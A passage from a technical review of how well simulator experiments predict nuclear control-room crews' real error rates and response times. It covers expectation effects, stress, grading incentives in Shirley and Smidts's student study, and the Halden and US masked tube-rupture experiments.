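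A change of threshold probably explains only part of the difference. Under the bell-curve model, the reported error rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the threshold had moved, cutting misses to 12 per cent would have raised false alarms to about 42 per cent, well above the 27 per cent observed. The laboratory readers may also have looked more carefully, but estimates from 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases are rough.

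If a missed cancer and a false alarm were equally bad, the ideal reader with a sensitivity of 1.4 would report almost nothing at one per cent prevalence and miss more than 99 per cent of cancers. The radiologists missed 30 per cent, presumably because they regard a missed cancer as far worse than a false alarm.

### Drivers and pilots

Braking experiments measure how much time a warning saves. Johansson and Rumar (1965), in *Driver's brake-reaction times*, stopped 321 drivers on the open road and told them they would hear a signal to brake within the next ten kilometres. They also tested five drivers repeatedly, with and without a warning. *Reaktionstid* (Herrstedt, 2007) reports that in the tests without a warning, a device in the driver's own car sounded at an unexpected moment, sometimes after several days of driving.

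Johansson and Rumar (1971), in *Drivers' brake reaction times*, found that drivers took 1.35 times as long to brake when surprised as when warned. They used this ratio, which came from only five drivers, to correct the times of 321 warned drivers. The corrected median was 0.9 seconds, and they estimated that a quarter of drivers would need more than 1.2 seconds. The Oak Ridge investigators had hoped to calibrate simulator times in much the same way.

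Other studies give different ratios. Herrstedt cites a similar study from 1984 that found 1.75. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) quotes estimates from a much-cited review by Green (2000): 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully anticipated event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering the driver's path. Drivers thus take about twice as long to react to a complete surprise as to an event they fully anticipate. The correction depends on what the driver is reacting to and how unexpected it is, even when the response is just pressing a brake pedal.

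Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented three abnormal events to 18 pilots, both in the form familiar from training and as surprises. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) report in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* that the pilots responded more slowly and less often correctly to the surprise versions. Landman and colleagues point out that Casner, Geven and Williams did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

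In one experiment, 20 airline pilots went through the same stall twice in a motion simulator, once with a warning and once without. With the warning, they knew that the stall would come when they crossed a landmark after three minutes. Without it, they believed that the stall exercises were over and that they were about to judge illusions of spatial disorientation. About five seconds before the landmark, the investigators drew the pilots' attention to a sickness scale beside the throttle and triggered the stall. Half the pilots had the warned stall first, and half had the surprise stall first. They rated their surprise at 1.4 out of 10 with the warning and 8.4 without it.

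| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who met the criterion when warned | When surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pitching the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pitch down promptly and far enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

If an analyst treated pitching down first as a separate task, its human error probability would be 0.2 with the warning and 0.7 without it. No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when warned.

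The average response time also rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Part of this delay may be the time pilots took to look back at the displays, and Landman and colleagues caution that the distraction probably affected the timings. The distraction less obviously explains why pilots used the controls in the wrong order once they had begun to respond.

All 20 pilots nevertheless recovered the aircraft both times without approaching a critical safety limit. An analyst who counted only loss of the aircraft would have recorded no failures in either condition. The size of an expectation effect therefore depends on whether the analyst counts departures from procedure or failures of the whole task.

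The experiment may understate how much surprise affects pilots on a routine flight, because these pilots were still in a simulator and had just practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. However, many of them struggled with the procedure even when warned, and Landman and colleagues could not rule out that thorough training would make performance resistant to surprise.

### From individuals to control-room crews

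Nuclear crews work in teams, have alarms and written procedures, and often have minutes to respond, whereas the drivers and pilots acted alone and had only seconds, and each radiologist judged one case at a time. The ratios from driving and flying, roughly 1.35 to 2, are too small to account for the sixfold to sevenfold difference that Oak Ridge found for boiling-water crews. Slow detection of faint signs in the plant could widen the gap, but so could the selection of field events and the other problems with those data.

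The effect of surprise on the probability of a late response also depends on whether it multiplies the response time or adds a fixed delay. In the earlier example, a plant crew had ten minutes to act, a median response time of three minutes and a 0.11 probability of being late. If expecting trouble halved response times in the simulator, the probability there would be about 0.03. If it saved only two seconds, as it did for the pilots, the probability would hardly change. A strong startle can have longer effects, and Diarra and colleagues cite research in which it impaired information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. That could be serious for a crew with three minutes to act, but much less so for one with half an hour.

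Expecting a fault should matter most when its first signs are faint, as in the gradual events of the Oak Ridge exercises or the small leak at the start of the licensing examination. A full rupture is much harder to overlook. Once it has forced the reactor to shut down, a crew in a real plant also knows that something is wrong, and its expectations are much closer to those of a simulator crew.

The two crews may still differ in how readily they look for a second fault. The examination combines the rupture with several other failures in a single run. Crews used to such scenarios have reason to keep looking for more failures after finding the first, while a crew in a real plant has less reason to expect so many at once.

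Written procedures make crews less dependent on expectation. The general emergency procedure, E-0, makes the crew work through the same checks whether or not anyone suspects a particular fault. But an operator can carry out a required check and still not recognise what is there. The radiologists also had to examine every case, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that medical images stay on the screen until the reader moves on, so a momentary glance away does not explain their misses. A gauge reading can also stay in view without anyone recognising its significance.

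Having several operators helps, though perhaps less than it would if their errors were independent. If three operators each independently missed a faint sign 51 per cent of the time, all three would miss it only 13 per cent of the time. But operators read the same instruments and talk to one another, so one operator's explanation of an odd reading can reassure the others. They also all expect a normal shift to remain normal.

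The nuclear records cannot show directly whether simulator crews monitor the plant more closely. Krois and Haas explain that observers could not be certain an operator had failed to check a display, so the investigators listed some monitoring tasks as "not observable". They could record to the second when an operator moved a switch, but not whether the operator had glanced at a gauge. Any extra monitoring appears in the records only through its effects, such as an earlier response.

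### Making trouble less predictable

Shirley and Smidts recommend including sessions of routine work without an accident. These make faults less predictable and expose false alarms. If every session contains a fault, a crew that suspects everything will usually be right, and its readiness to suspect a fault will be mistaken for skill.

Making accidents rarer takes more simulator time. If ten crews each face one 90-minute accident, the sessions take 15 hours. If only one session in ten contains an accident, the same ten accidents require 100 sessions and 150 hours. At one in a hundred, they require 1,500 hours. For the ideal operator with d′ = 3, reducing faults from half the trials to a tenth raises misses from 7 to 22 per cent, only about a third of the way to the 51 per cent expected when one trial in a hundred contains a fault. The Oak Ridge investigators already depended on utilities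 that lent their simulators voluntarily, and both groups would find it hard to spare another hundred hours for sessions without accidents.

An easier approach is to include the uneventful period in the session itself. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* describes a 45-minute anaesthesia simulation in which the participant took over an operation already in progress. Relatively uneventful phases came before and after the incidents. In the licensing examination, the crew has only five minutes of normal operation before the leak begins. A longer wait may let participants' attention relax, but they can still expect something to happen before they leave.

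Distractor tasks occupy people with ordinary work so that they think less about the simulation. In the anaesthesia study, providers supervised a junior colleague, which reduced their hypervigilance. For nuclear crews, Shirley and Smidts suggest a plant maintenance procedure that does not alter the plant's state during the period of interest. However, the task may make the crew too busy as well as less suspicious. A slower response might then reflect workload, just as some of the surprised pilots' delay may have come from looking away. A task that operators often perform on a real shift is the safest choice because it also makes the exercise more representative.

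The cover story in the stall experiment is a stronger remedy, but it is hard to use repeatedly on the same people. Landman and colleagues excluded pilots who had taken part in similar experiments. Nuclear operators return to the simulator throughout their careers and would soon stop believing promises of an uneventful session. The deception could also damage their trust in their instructors.

An unannounced drill in the workplace comes closest to removing the expectation. The inserted mammograms worked this way, and Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely check screening quality with this method. The study took considerable preparation. The investigators had to invent patient names and records, keep the test cases out of official reports and get the radiologists' consent, then add the cases slowly enough not to make cancer noticeably more common. If a radiologist tried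 to enter a final abnormal report, the investigators revealed that the case was a test.

A nuclear plant cannot safely copy this procedure for a tube rupture. False readings in a working control room could distract the crew from a real fault or lead it to shut down the reactor. An unannounced drill in the plant would have to stop at a harmless early step, such as answering a test signal, so it would not test how the crew diagnoses and controls the accident. Instructors can introduce a fault during what the crew believes is a routine simulator exercise, but the crew still knows it is in a simulator.

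Making people more alert at work might also narrow the gap. Evans and colleagues note that, in the laboratory, researchers can change how people search for rare targets by first showing them a burst of images in which targets are common. Regular simulator training might have a similar effect on plant crews, but it is not known how long any extra alertness would last on an ordinary shift.

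## No real consequences: stress, effort and the student-operator experiment

A crew in a simulator knows that its mistakes cannot injure anyone or damage a reactor. The crew is spared the fear and shock of a real accident, so it may make fewer errors than it would in the plant. But it may also try less hard, which Shirley and Smidts call cavalier behaviour, and so make more errors. Claims about the effect of fear rest mostly on assumption and opinion. Effort is easier to study because investigators can raise the stakes by grading a session, as Shirley and Smidts did with student operators.

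### Allowances for shock and stress

The draft design standard, ANSI N660, allowed for operators' initial shock in its time margins. According to Bott and Haas, the trial version set these at ten minutes for the mildest of three classes of event and 20 minutes for each of the other two. Operators also needed this time to diagnose the event, plan their response and check that the automatic systems had worked, so the extra ten minutes are not an estimate of how long shock lasts.

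Risk analysts allow for stress by raising the human error probability (HEP). A standard source, Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). THERP treats stress as a performance shaping factor, a condition that raises or lowers the HEP. It has four levels of stress (very low, optimum, moderately high and extremely high), with separate values for experienced staff and novices. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator fails a task one time in 100 at the optimum level, and that the extreme stress of a severe accident multiplies the HEP by five. The HEP in the accident is then 0.05.

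The names of the levels imply that people perform best somewhere in the middle. A careless simulator crew would then be below the optimum and a frightened plant crew above it, and both would make more errors than an alert, calm crew. We therefore cannot tell which of the two would do worse just from knowing that the simulator removes fear.

Few data supported such values. The handbook's chapter on stress discusses studies by Ronan and by Berkun, in a section headed "The Data Problem", before deriving an HEP for extreme stress. Bott and Haas say that the data then used for plant operators came mainly from other occupations, such as aviation and the military, or from expert opinion. They found virtually no objective data on operators in severe accidents. Swain and Guttmann consider their probabilities adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant, and for gross comparisons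 among plants, which is closer to a claim of relative validity than of absolute validity.

### Why the severity finding does not settle the matter

Krois and Haas report no increase in response times with accident severity in the Oak Ridge simulator exercises, although response times should rise with severity if severe accidents shock crews.

However, the draft standard assumed that danger causes the delay, and a simulated pipe break is no more dangerous than a simulated pump failure. A crew could respond equally fast to both in the simulator and still hesitate when a real pipe broke. Krois and Haas are themselves most doubtful about extrapolating to rare events that put operators under high stress and workload.

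Two features of the exercises could also have hidden any delay. A severe event often produces clearer signals than a mild one, so crews may notice it sooner and make up any time they lose to shock. Timing also stopped at the first correct action, which operators often know by heart. Shock might do more harm to the less practised steps that follow.

The finding does count against another possible reason for longer margins, that severe events are harder to work out even for a calm crew. Crews with nothing to fear did not need more time for severe events than for milder ones, at least up to the first correct action.

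### Plant operators on stress

Bott and Haas surveyed operators at the plants they visited. The survey described an operator's response in four phases, beginning with a period of shock in which the operator takes no positive action. Of 43 operators, 37 agreed that this was a reasonably accurate general description. Two disagreed, and both said that the shock was negligible or did not exist. Some of those who agreed had similar reservations, and one preferred the word "surprise" or "recognition". People tend to accept a ready-made description when asked a yes-or-no question, so the 37 agreements are weaker evidence for a shock phase than they seem.

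Survey respondents also named the most and least stressful events and gave their reasons. Among 30 operators of pressurised-water reactors, 25 put a loss of coolant among the three most stressful events, and 21 included a break in the main steam line. Bott and Haas grouped the reasons into five categories.

| Reason | Times given for high stress | Times the opposite was given for low stress |
|---|---|---|
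| Serious consequences for people or the plant | 18 | 7 |
| Uncertainty about what is happening or what to do | 6 | 0 |
| Fear of performing badly | 4 | 13 |
| Fear of losing control of the plant | 3 | 5 |
| Other, such as inexperience with the event | 5 | 4 |

Half of the reasons for high stress concerned consequences, which the simulator removes. Simulator crews therefore seem to be missing the largest single source of stress. They still face uncertainty and the fear of performing badly, and an audience of instructors may well increase that fear.

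The operators also estimated how long they would take to respond. Their estimates averaged 111 seconds for the events they thought would take longest and 35 seconds for those they thought would be quickest. The events they expected to take longest overlapped more with those they listed as stressful than with those they listed as hard to diagnose.

These estimates are not reliable measures of actual response times. For an unneeded start of a plant's emergency injection, the operators estimated that they would typically find the cause and deal with it in 0.3 minutes, but the median in plant records was 1.7 minutes. For a relief valve that sticks open, they estimated 0.35 minutes to recognise the problem and try to close the valve, but the few usable records gave 5.1 minutes. Bott and Haas resolved doubtful records in favour of longer times, which may explain part of the gap. Neither event is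 a severe accident, so the records do not show whether stress widens the gap.

A rough calculation shows how much the probability of a late response depends on the length of the shock. In the earlier example, a plant crew with ten minutes to act and a median response time of three minutes had a 0.11 probability of being late. If the whole 76-second difference between the operators' two averages were shock, and the crew lost that time before it could begin, the probability would rise to about 0.14. If shock took up the draft standard's extra ten minutes, the crew would always be late.

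Stress may change what operators do as well as how fast they do it. Some operators told Bott and Haas that in a very serious event they would set the prescribed steps aside and secure a few essentials by any available means, chiefly that the control rods were in and that water covered the core. A simulator crew has less reason to do this, because no real core is at risk and instructors are watching how the crew uses the procedures. If plant crews behave this way, simulator data could give a wrong estimate of how often they depart from procedure but a fair estimate of how often they save the core.

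### Stress in the simulator

Simulator sessions can also be stressful. *Operator Stress*, by Patterson, Bradley and Artiss, describes the simulator tests that Canadian control-room operators and shift supervisors take to qualify for their licences. The candidate may face three or four hours of simulated faults in front of at least three examiners and representatives of management, while the other crew members follow a script.

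In Patterson and colleagues' summary of psychological theory, an event is more stressful if people cannot control or predict it, or if it tests their limits and their view of themselves as competent. A warning usually reduces the stress because it gives them time to prepare. By these criteria, an ordinary training session should be less stressful than a real accident because the crew is ready for trouble. This is less clear for a licensing test, which poses no danger but puts the candidate's career at stake. This argument is theoretical and does not draw on measurements comparing candidates with plant crews.

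Operators in the later Oak Ridge experiments rated the time pressure, mental effort and stress of each exercise, and the experimenters combined the three ratings into a workload score from 0 to 100. Krois and Haas report that the scores differed significantly among the four simulated emergencies, so crews evidently found some more demanding than others. However, the combined score does not isolate stress, and there were no ratings from real events to compare it with.

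Heart rate or stress hormones would allow a more direct comparison between the simulator and the plant, but Krois and Haas list no physiological measurements among their methods. Data from real accidents would also be very hard to collect, because operators might have to wear monitors for years before one of them faced a serious accident. Even then, a faster heartbeat in the plant would show only that the crew was more aroused, not that it made more errors.

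### Thirty students and two kinds of session

Investigators can change effort more easily than fear. Shirley and Smidts suggest giving participants any reward for an earnest attempt, regardless of the result. In their own experiment the incentive was a course grade.

The participants were 30 students on a nuclear operations course at Ohio State University. They worked in pairs. One student read the procedures and gave directions while the other read the instruments and operated the controls. In 2014, 14 students each faced a simple and a more complex tube rupture, with a different partner each time. In 2015, 16 students formed eight fixed crews, and each crew did two ungraded practice sessions and then two graded examination sessions.

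Half of the 2015 crews faced only accidents they had studied, a tube rupture and a loss of coolant. The other half also faced harder versions, in which a steam line broke as well as the tube, or a stuck relief valve came before the loss of coolant. The analysis included all 32 sessions from 2015 but only nine of the 14 from 2014, because the 2014 students completed the survey online after leaving and submitted none for the other five sessions.

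After each session the students watched a video of their performance, reviewed the scenario and answered questions on four subjects:

- **Unreality.** How real did the simulator feel, from "a college student in a simulator" to an operator in a nuclear plant? Shirley and Smidts reversed the scale, so a high score means that it felt artificial.
- **Preparedness.** How prepared was the student for this scenario?
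- **Expectations.** How likely was a tube rupture, a steam line break, a loss of coolant or something else?
- **Worry.** Did the student worry that a poor performance would lower their grades?

An unbiased student would give each of the four accidents a 25 per cent chance. Suppose the accident is a tube rupture and a student gives 50 per cent to a tube rupture, 50 per cent to a steam line break and nothing to the other two. The shift of 0.25 towards the steam line break counts as false expectation. The other three shifts, which add up to 0.75, count as correct expectation. Shirley and Smidts divide both by 1.5, the largest possible total, which gives scores of 0.17 for false expectation and 0.50 for correct expectation.

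Shirley and Smidts measured two intervals. The trip time ran until the crew shut down the reactor, and roughly reflects how long they took to recognise a serious accident. The diagnosis time ran from the shutdown until the crew left the general emergency procedure for good and opened one for a specific accident. It does not show whether the diagnosis was correct, because the crew may have chosen the wrong procedure. Shirley and Smidts divided each time by the average for its scenario to analyse easy and hard accidents together.

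### Structural equations and mediation

Structural equation modelling estimates several linked equations at once. The analyst first decides which variables may affect which others, and so supplies the direction of each link. A computer then estimates the strength of the links by adjusting the coefficients until the relationships implied by the equations match those in the data as closely as possible.

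The more detailed of the two models has this form:

M = aX + error

R = c′X + bM + error

Here X stands for the conditions, such as whether the session was graded or how good the crew was. M stands for the survey measures, and R for the response times. Since there are several of each, a, b and c′ are really tables of coefficients. Putting the first equation into the second gives the total effect of a condition on a response time:

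c = c′ + ab

The product ab is the mediated effect, the part of grading's effect that works through the survey measure. For example, grading might make the simulator feel more real, which might lead crews to shut down sooner. The coefficient c′ covers any other effect of grading.

The other model replaces the separate survey measures with one unmeasured quantity, B, which stands for simulator bias as a whole:

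B = AX

R = GX + kB + error

M = LB + error

The computer estimates B from the survey answers that tend to vary together. Only unreality, preparedness and worry contributed to B. False expectations did not, although the first model linked them to both response times. Shirley and Smidts conclude that simulator bias is not a single quantity, which is a reason to prefer the model with separate measures.

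### What went with faster and slower responses

The table gives the main results from the detailed model. A standardised coefficient of 0.28 means that when the first variable is one standard deviation higher, the second is 0.28 standard deviations higher. The p-value is the probability of seeing a coefficient at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually count a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

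| Link | Standardised coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Graded session → unreality | −0.43 | 0.046 |
| Unreality → trip time | 0.28 | 0.056 |
| False expectations → trip time | −0.22 | 0.116 |
| False expectations → diagnosis time | 0.17 | 0.103 |
| Worry about grades → diagnosis time | −0.22 | 0.195 |
| Tendency to report stress → diagnosis time | 0.31 | 0.107 |
| Familiarity score → false expectations | −0.27 | 0.233 |

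The simulator felt less artificial in graded sessions, and crews that found it less artificial shut the reactor down sooner. Multiplying the coefficients for these two relationships gives a mediated effect of −0.12 (p = 0.081). In the original units, grading was associated with a drop of 1.12 levels on the five-level unreality scale, and each additional level was associated with a 7.1 per cent longer trip time. Grading therefore cut the trip time by about 8 per cent, or roughly 42 seconds from an average of 530. This is consistent with students being somewhat careless when nothing depends on the result.

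The question about worry was a poor measure of the incentive, because students did not worry more about their grades in graded sessions. Worry was higher among students who rated their teamwork as poor or tended to report more stress than others in the same scenario. Worried crews also moved through the diagnosis slightly faster. Shirley and Smidts suggest that these crews may have rushed to look competent, while crews that worked well together took more time to discuss their decisions.

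Crews that tended to report more stress took longer to diagnose the accident. This is the experiment's only evidence on stress and performance, and it fits the assumption that stress slows people down. But it compares students who report more stress with those who report less, and does not show how any of them would react to real danger.

False expectations sped up reactor shutdown but slowed diagnosis. Operators shut down the reactor in any severe accident, often before they know the cause, so a student who expects the wrong accident is still ready to act. The student then has to abandon the wrong idea before choosing a procedure. At an average false-expectation score of 0.14, the model implies a shutdown about 7 per cent faster and a diagnosis about 6 per cent slower than with no false expectations. A simulator that leads crews to expect the wrong accident could therefore make them look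 better at shutdown and worse at diagnosis.

The familiarity results are hard to interpret. Shirley and Smidts report that, as they had predicted, students had fewer false expectations when the accident was more familiar. But their description of the familiarity score is inconsistent, because it runs from 0 for the least familiar scenarios to 1 for the most familiar, yet crews that met only familiar accidents have scores of 0 or 0.25. If the scale actually runs the other way, students had more false expectations when the accident was more familiar. The link is also too weak (p = 0.233) to settle which reading is right. Crews that met a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar accidents took longer to diagnose them (0.31, p = 0.158), but the mixture had no detectable effect on what they expected.

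### Reasons for caution

Shirley and Smidts present the experiment as a demonstration of a method, and they used lenient criteria for keeping links in their model. They started with all 56 links that their equations allow, removed those with a standardised coefficient below 0.1, and then removed those with high p-values. They give the p-value limit as 0.2 in one place and 0.25 in another. If none of the 56 links were real, about 11 to 14 would be expected to pass that limit by chance. The final model has 18 links. Six of them have p-values below 0.05, and none of those six connects a survey measure to a response time.

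The 41 sessions are also not independent, because eight crews supplied 32 of them, so a crew of quick students who found the simulator convincing would appear four times. As a check, Shirley and Smidts drew 1,000 new samples at random from the 41 sessions and fitted the model to each. The fitting reached a solution for only about half of the samples. The resulting 90 per cent interval for the effect of unreality on trip time just includes zero. Resampling single sessions does not correct for having the same crews several times.

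Grading is also confounded with practice. In 2015 the graded sessions always came last, and crews in the familiar-only group were examined on the same two accidents they had just practised, in reverse order. The crews may have been quicker and found the simulator more real because they were used to it. The model gives slight support for this, since the better-trained students of 2015 also tended to find the simulator more real than those of 2014. Grading half the crews in their first sessions and the other half in their last would separate the effects of grading and practice.

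The timing of the survey is also a problem, because students answered it after they had performed, watched the video and reviewed the scenario. A crew that had recognised the accident quickly might well say afterwards that it had felt like real operators, in which case the fast response caused the feeling rather than resulting from it. Answers about what students had expected could also reflect what they had since learned. Nobody measured effort directly, and a feeling of unreality does not necessarily mean low effort.

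Licensed operators might also put more effort than students into an ungraded session out of professional habit, or take it less seriously because they have done many more sessions. The equipment also differed. Ohio State's simulator shows the control panels on screens, and some students had trouble working the switches or finding out how to open a valve.

### From the students to a control room

Shirley and Smidts also show how an analyst could use such a model to predict response times in a plant. They assume that a control room has the lowest possible unreality score, 1, compared with an average of 3 in the simulator. They set false expectations to zero instead of 0.14. For worry they use the maximum of 3 instead of the average of 2, so that fear for a course grade stands in for an operator's concern about a real accident. The changes in the two scaled times are then

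trip: 0.071 × (−2) − 0.493 × (−0.14) = −0.073

diagnosis: 0.421 × (−0.14) − 0.067 × 1 = −0.126

The average trip time falls from 530 seconds to about 491, and the average diagnosis time from 895 seconds to about 782. Together, these reductions save two and a half minutes, about ten per cent of the total.

This prediction is the opposite of the Oak Ridge result for boiling-water reactors, where plant crews were much slower than simulator crews. Shirley and Smidts also say they would generally expect operators to need more time in the control room. The model predicts faster responses because it leaves out the main reasons for slower ones. It has no term for the shock of a real accident, and its expectation score covers which accident the students expected but not the fact that they expected one at all. The remaining effect comes mostly from taking the task more seriously, which makes the predicted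 crew faster.

### How many sessions would be enough

With 41 sessions, a model that matched reality very closely would have had only a 16 per cent chance of passing Shirley and Smidts's test for a good fit. They calculate that 204 sessions would raise this chance to 80 per cent, and that 338 would give a 90 per cent chance under a stricter version of the test. They recommend about 300 sessions for the two models in the experiment.

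Detecting a mediated effect can take more sessions, because the estimate depends on two links. If both links are small, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect requires 558 sessions. The route from grading through unreality to trip time has a medium first link and a weaker second one. Under the guidelines Shirley and Smidts adopt, detecting an effect of that size would take about 124 sessions, three times as many as they had.

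Better questions would reduce the number of sessions needed. With three separate measures of each bias, a model of similar scope might need only about 90 to 140, and Shirley and Smidts suggest around 200 as a general target. They also recommend using experienced operators and balancing the crews for teamwork and skill. SACADA, the NRC's scheme for collecting data from training simulators, was expected to cover about 560 scenarios a year, more than enough. But it does not record simulator bias, so operators would also have to report how real each session felt and which accident they had expected.

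## Practised scenarios and unfamiliar events

Operators have already practised most of the accidents that instructors like to use in a training simulator. At the plant whose crews took part in the Halden study, operators normally rehearse a steam generator tube rupture twice a year. They practise the general emergency procedure, E-0, at least ten times a year, according to Bye and colleagues. A simulator run of a plain tube rupture therefore largely measures how quickly a crew recognises familiar signs and moves to the matching procedure.

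Practising a scenario beforehand does not necessarily make a crew's simulator error rate unrealistic, because the same crew would bring the same training to a real tube rupture. The rate becomes misleading when real accidents differ from the practised ones, since crews then perform better in the simulator than they would in the plant. Investigators can add failures to make the scenario less familiar, but a scenario with many failures can make crews perform worse than they would in an ordinary accident.

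### The plain and the masked tube rupture

At Halden, each of 14 crews of three licensed operators faced two versions of a tube rupture. Their own plant had conventional control panels, so the investigators first gave them about eight hours of training on Halden's screens and on the differences between the two plants.

In the plain version, a tube ruptures and radiation alarms sound almost at once. In the masked version, a large steam line breaks at nearly the same time as the tube. The reactor shuts down automatically and valves close off the steam lines, as they should. The investigators also disabled the remaining radiation indications on the steam side. The crew therefore sees signs of a broken steam line, but not the radiation readings that normally indicate a ruptured tube. Their main remaining clue is the rising water level in one steam generator.

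In both versions the crew had to identify the ruptured generator and isolate it.

| | Plain rupture | Masked rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews that missed the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Range of times | 10 to 21 minutes | 20 to 45 minutes |
| Median time | 15 minutes | about 26 minutes |
| Average time from starting E-0 to opening the tube rupture procedure, E-3 | 7 minutes | almost 21 minutes |
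| Average time to isolate the generator after that | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Every crew took longer over the masked rupture, and almost all of the delay came from working out what was wrong (last two rows). In the plain version, all 14 crews moved to E-3 from the radiation check in E-0. In the masked version, that check gave most crews nothing to act on. Most of them eventually inferred the rupture from the rising water level and opened E-3 without a specific instruction to do so.

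In the plain version, the two fastest crews recognised the rupture from their training and worked ahead of the written steps. The slowest crew, which missed the limit by about 90 seconds, also noticed the signs early, but it held a meeting before changing procedures and checked everything thoroughly, which Bye and colleagues regard as good practice that slowed it down. In the masked version, one of the fast crews shut off all feedwater to the generator to find out whether feedwater was causing the level to rise. One slow crew spent ten minutes at the radiation step, and others held meetings that ended without a clear plan.

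Crews' speed in the practised, plain version of the rupture only moderately predicted their speed in the unfamiliar, masked version, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. The slowest crew in the plain version met the time limit in the masked one. The crew that took 45 minutes in the masked version had been in the faster half in the plain version.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of familiarity. Most crews said afterwards that they had trained on all the events in the masked version, though not necessarily in that combination. The masked version also gave them less information, which would probably have slowed even a crew that had practised it.

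### Expecting the wrong accident

Practice can encourage prominent hypothesis bias by leading a crew to expect one particular accident and interpret the indications accordingly. It also teaches crews which signs to expect from each accident, and so what to conclude when a sign is missing.

Bayes' rule shows how these two effects combine. Suppose a crew sees a rising water level and no radiation, and considers only two explanations, a ruptured tube and too much feedwater. If the crew gave the rupture a probability p before looking for radiation, then afterwards

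P(rupture) = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Here a is the probability of seeing no radiation if a tube has ruptured, and b is the same probability if the cause is excess feedwater. Excess feedwater produces no radiation, so b is 1. The other figures are invented. The radiation alarms sounded in almost every rupture the crew has practised, so the crew takes a to be 0.02. If the crew's initial probability of a rupture, p, was 50 per cent, the silent alarms lower that probability to 2 per cent. If the crew strongly expected a rupture, with p at 90 per cent, the probability falls to 15 per cent. If the crew expected something else, with p at 10 per cent, it falls to 0.2 per cent.

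In the masked scenario, the correct value of a is close to 1 because the steam lines are shut and the monitors have failed. The absence of a radiation reading is therefore uninformative, and the crew should not change its estimate. Bye and colleagues report that most, and perhaps all, crews did not consider that the closed steam lines would prevent a radiation reading.

One of the slow crews took 32 minutes to isolate the generator. It settled early on a steam line break, interpreted later indications to fit, and appears to have twice ruled out a tube rupture because it saw no radiation. Bye and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The crew was right that a steam line had broken, but the break did not explain the rising water level. Another slow crew heard that steam in the turbine building was clearing and concluded that it had isolated the break, which did not explain the level either.

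A crew in a real plant could make the same mistake, because the signs of the steam line break came first and were strong. The simulator adds bias only if the setting changes what the crew expects. A crew that knows that instructors often use tube ruptures may suspect one sooner than it would at work. This helps if a tube has ruptured but can slow the diagnosis of other faults, as false expectations seemed to do among the student operators.

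### Masked faults with and without practice

In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) tested four crews on a US plant's training simulator. The crews faced one fault that was hidden but familiar, which helps to separate the effect of masking from that of unfamiliarity.

| Event | What hid the problem | Earlier training | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tube rupture | Nothing | Frequent | 0 of 3 |
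| Loss of all feedwater | A meter showed full flow, but an open valve diverted the water | Similar faults, including the open valve | 0 of 4 |
| Tube rupture while the crew was restoring feedwater | The feedwater seemed to explain the rising level, and no radiation alarm sounded | Several kinds of tube rupture, but not this one | 3 of 4 |
| Loss of cooling water to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps | A failed electrical panel set off many other alarms | Only as part of a loss of outside power, about every two years | 4 of 4 |

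(A simulator problem kept one crew out of the plain tube rupture.)

In the loss of feedwater, nothing in the control room showed the position of the open valve, and the plant computer did not indicate that the crew should switch to the procedure for lost cooling. All four crews still noticed that the water level was falling despite the apparent flow. They started emergency cooling 10 to 17 minutes after shutting down the reactor, well within the 45 minutes allowed. The plant had experienced this valve fault before, and the crews had trained on it. So masking alone does not make crews fail, at least when they have practised the fault and have plenty of time.

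The two events with many failures combined unfamiliarity with other difficulties. In the masked tube rupture, all four crews recognised the rupture and eventually isolated the generator, but three did not complete all the required actions within 40 minutes. Three crews were also occupied with procedures that took priority. In the loss of cooling water, the crews had seven to nine minutes before the pump seals became too hot. Three crews stopped the reactor coolant pumps in time and the fourth was about a minute late, but none started the backup pump that would have supplied water to the seals.

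For the plain rupture, which had no failures in three runs, Forester and colleagues calculate a 90 per cent interval for the HEP of 0.0006 to 0.44. For the loss of cooling water, the interval is 0.64 to 1.

The US study also addressed some HRA specialists' concern that Halden's results from European crews would not apply to American ones. Forester and colleagues found similar variability among crews in both studies and no strong evidence of a crew effect. However, a study of four crews at one plant could easily miss a moderate difference. Agreement between two simulators also does not show that either matches a plant.

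*The International HRA Empirical Study*, an NRC report that draws together the lessons from Halden, suggests that the results may extend to other initiating events because the scenarios reflect the typical use of emergency procedures. This argument is weaker for accidents that the procedures fit badly.

### When the procedures do not fit

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, built accidents of this kind. They analysed 38 runs from regular training at two plants, with up to 11 crews in each event. The crews included working shifts and crews of plant staff.

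In one simulated accident, coolant leaked from the reactor into a low-pressure cooling system outside the containment building. A relief valve in that system discharged into a tank inside containment, and the tank burst, so radiation appeared where it would in an ordinary coolant leak. The investigators timed the event so that the written steps led crews to the procedure for an ordinary leak. At one plant, that procedure included an instruction to try to identify and isolate the leak, but no method for doing so. The other plant had a procedure for the actual accident, but the written steps did not always lead to it. Most crews at both plants looked for the source themselves, using system diagrams and alarm printouts as well as the procedures.

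The other accident was a loss of feedwater in which a relief valve leaked although its indicator showed it as closed. Crews had to notice that their own cooling of the plant could not fully explain the changes in the reactor coolant system, and most did. At one plant, crews restored feedwater and then returned to a procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most realised they should not follow those steps.

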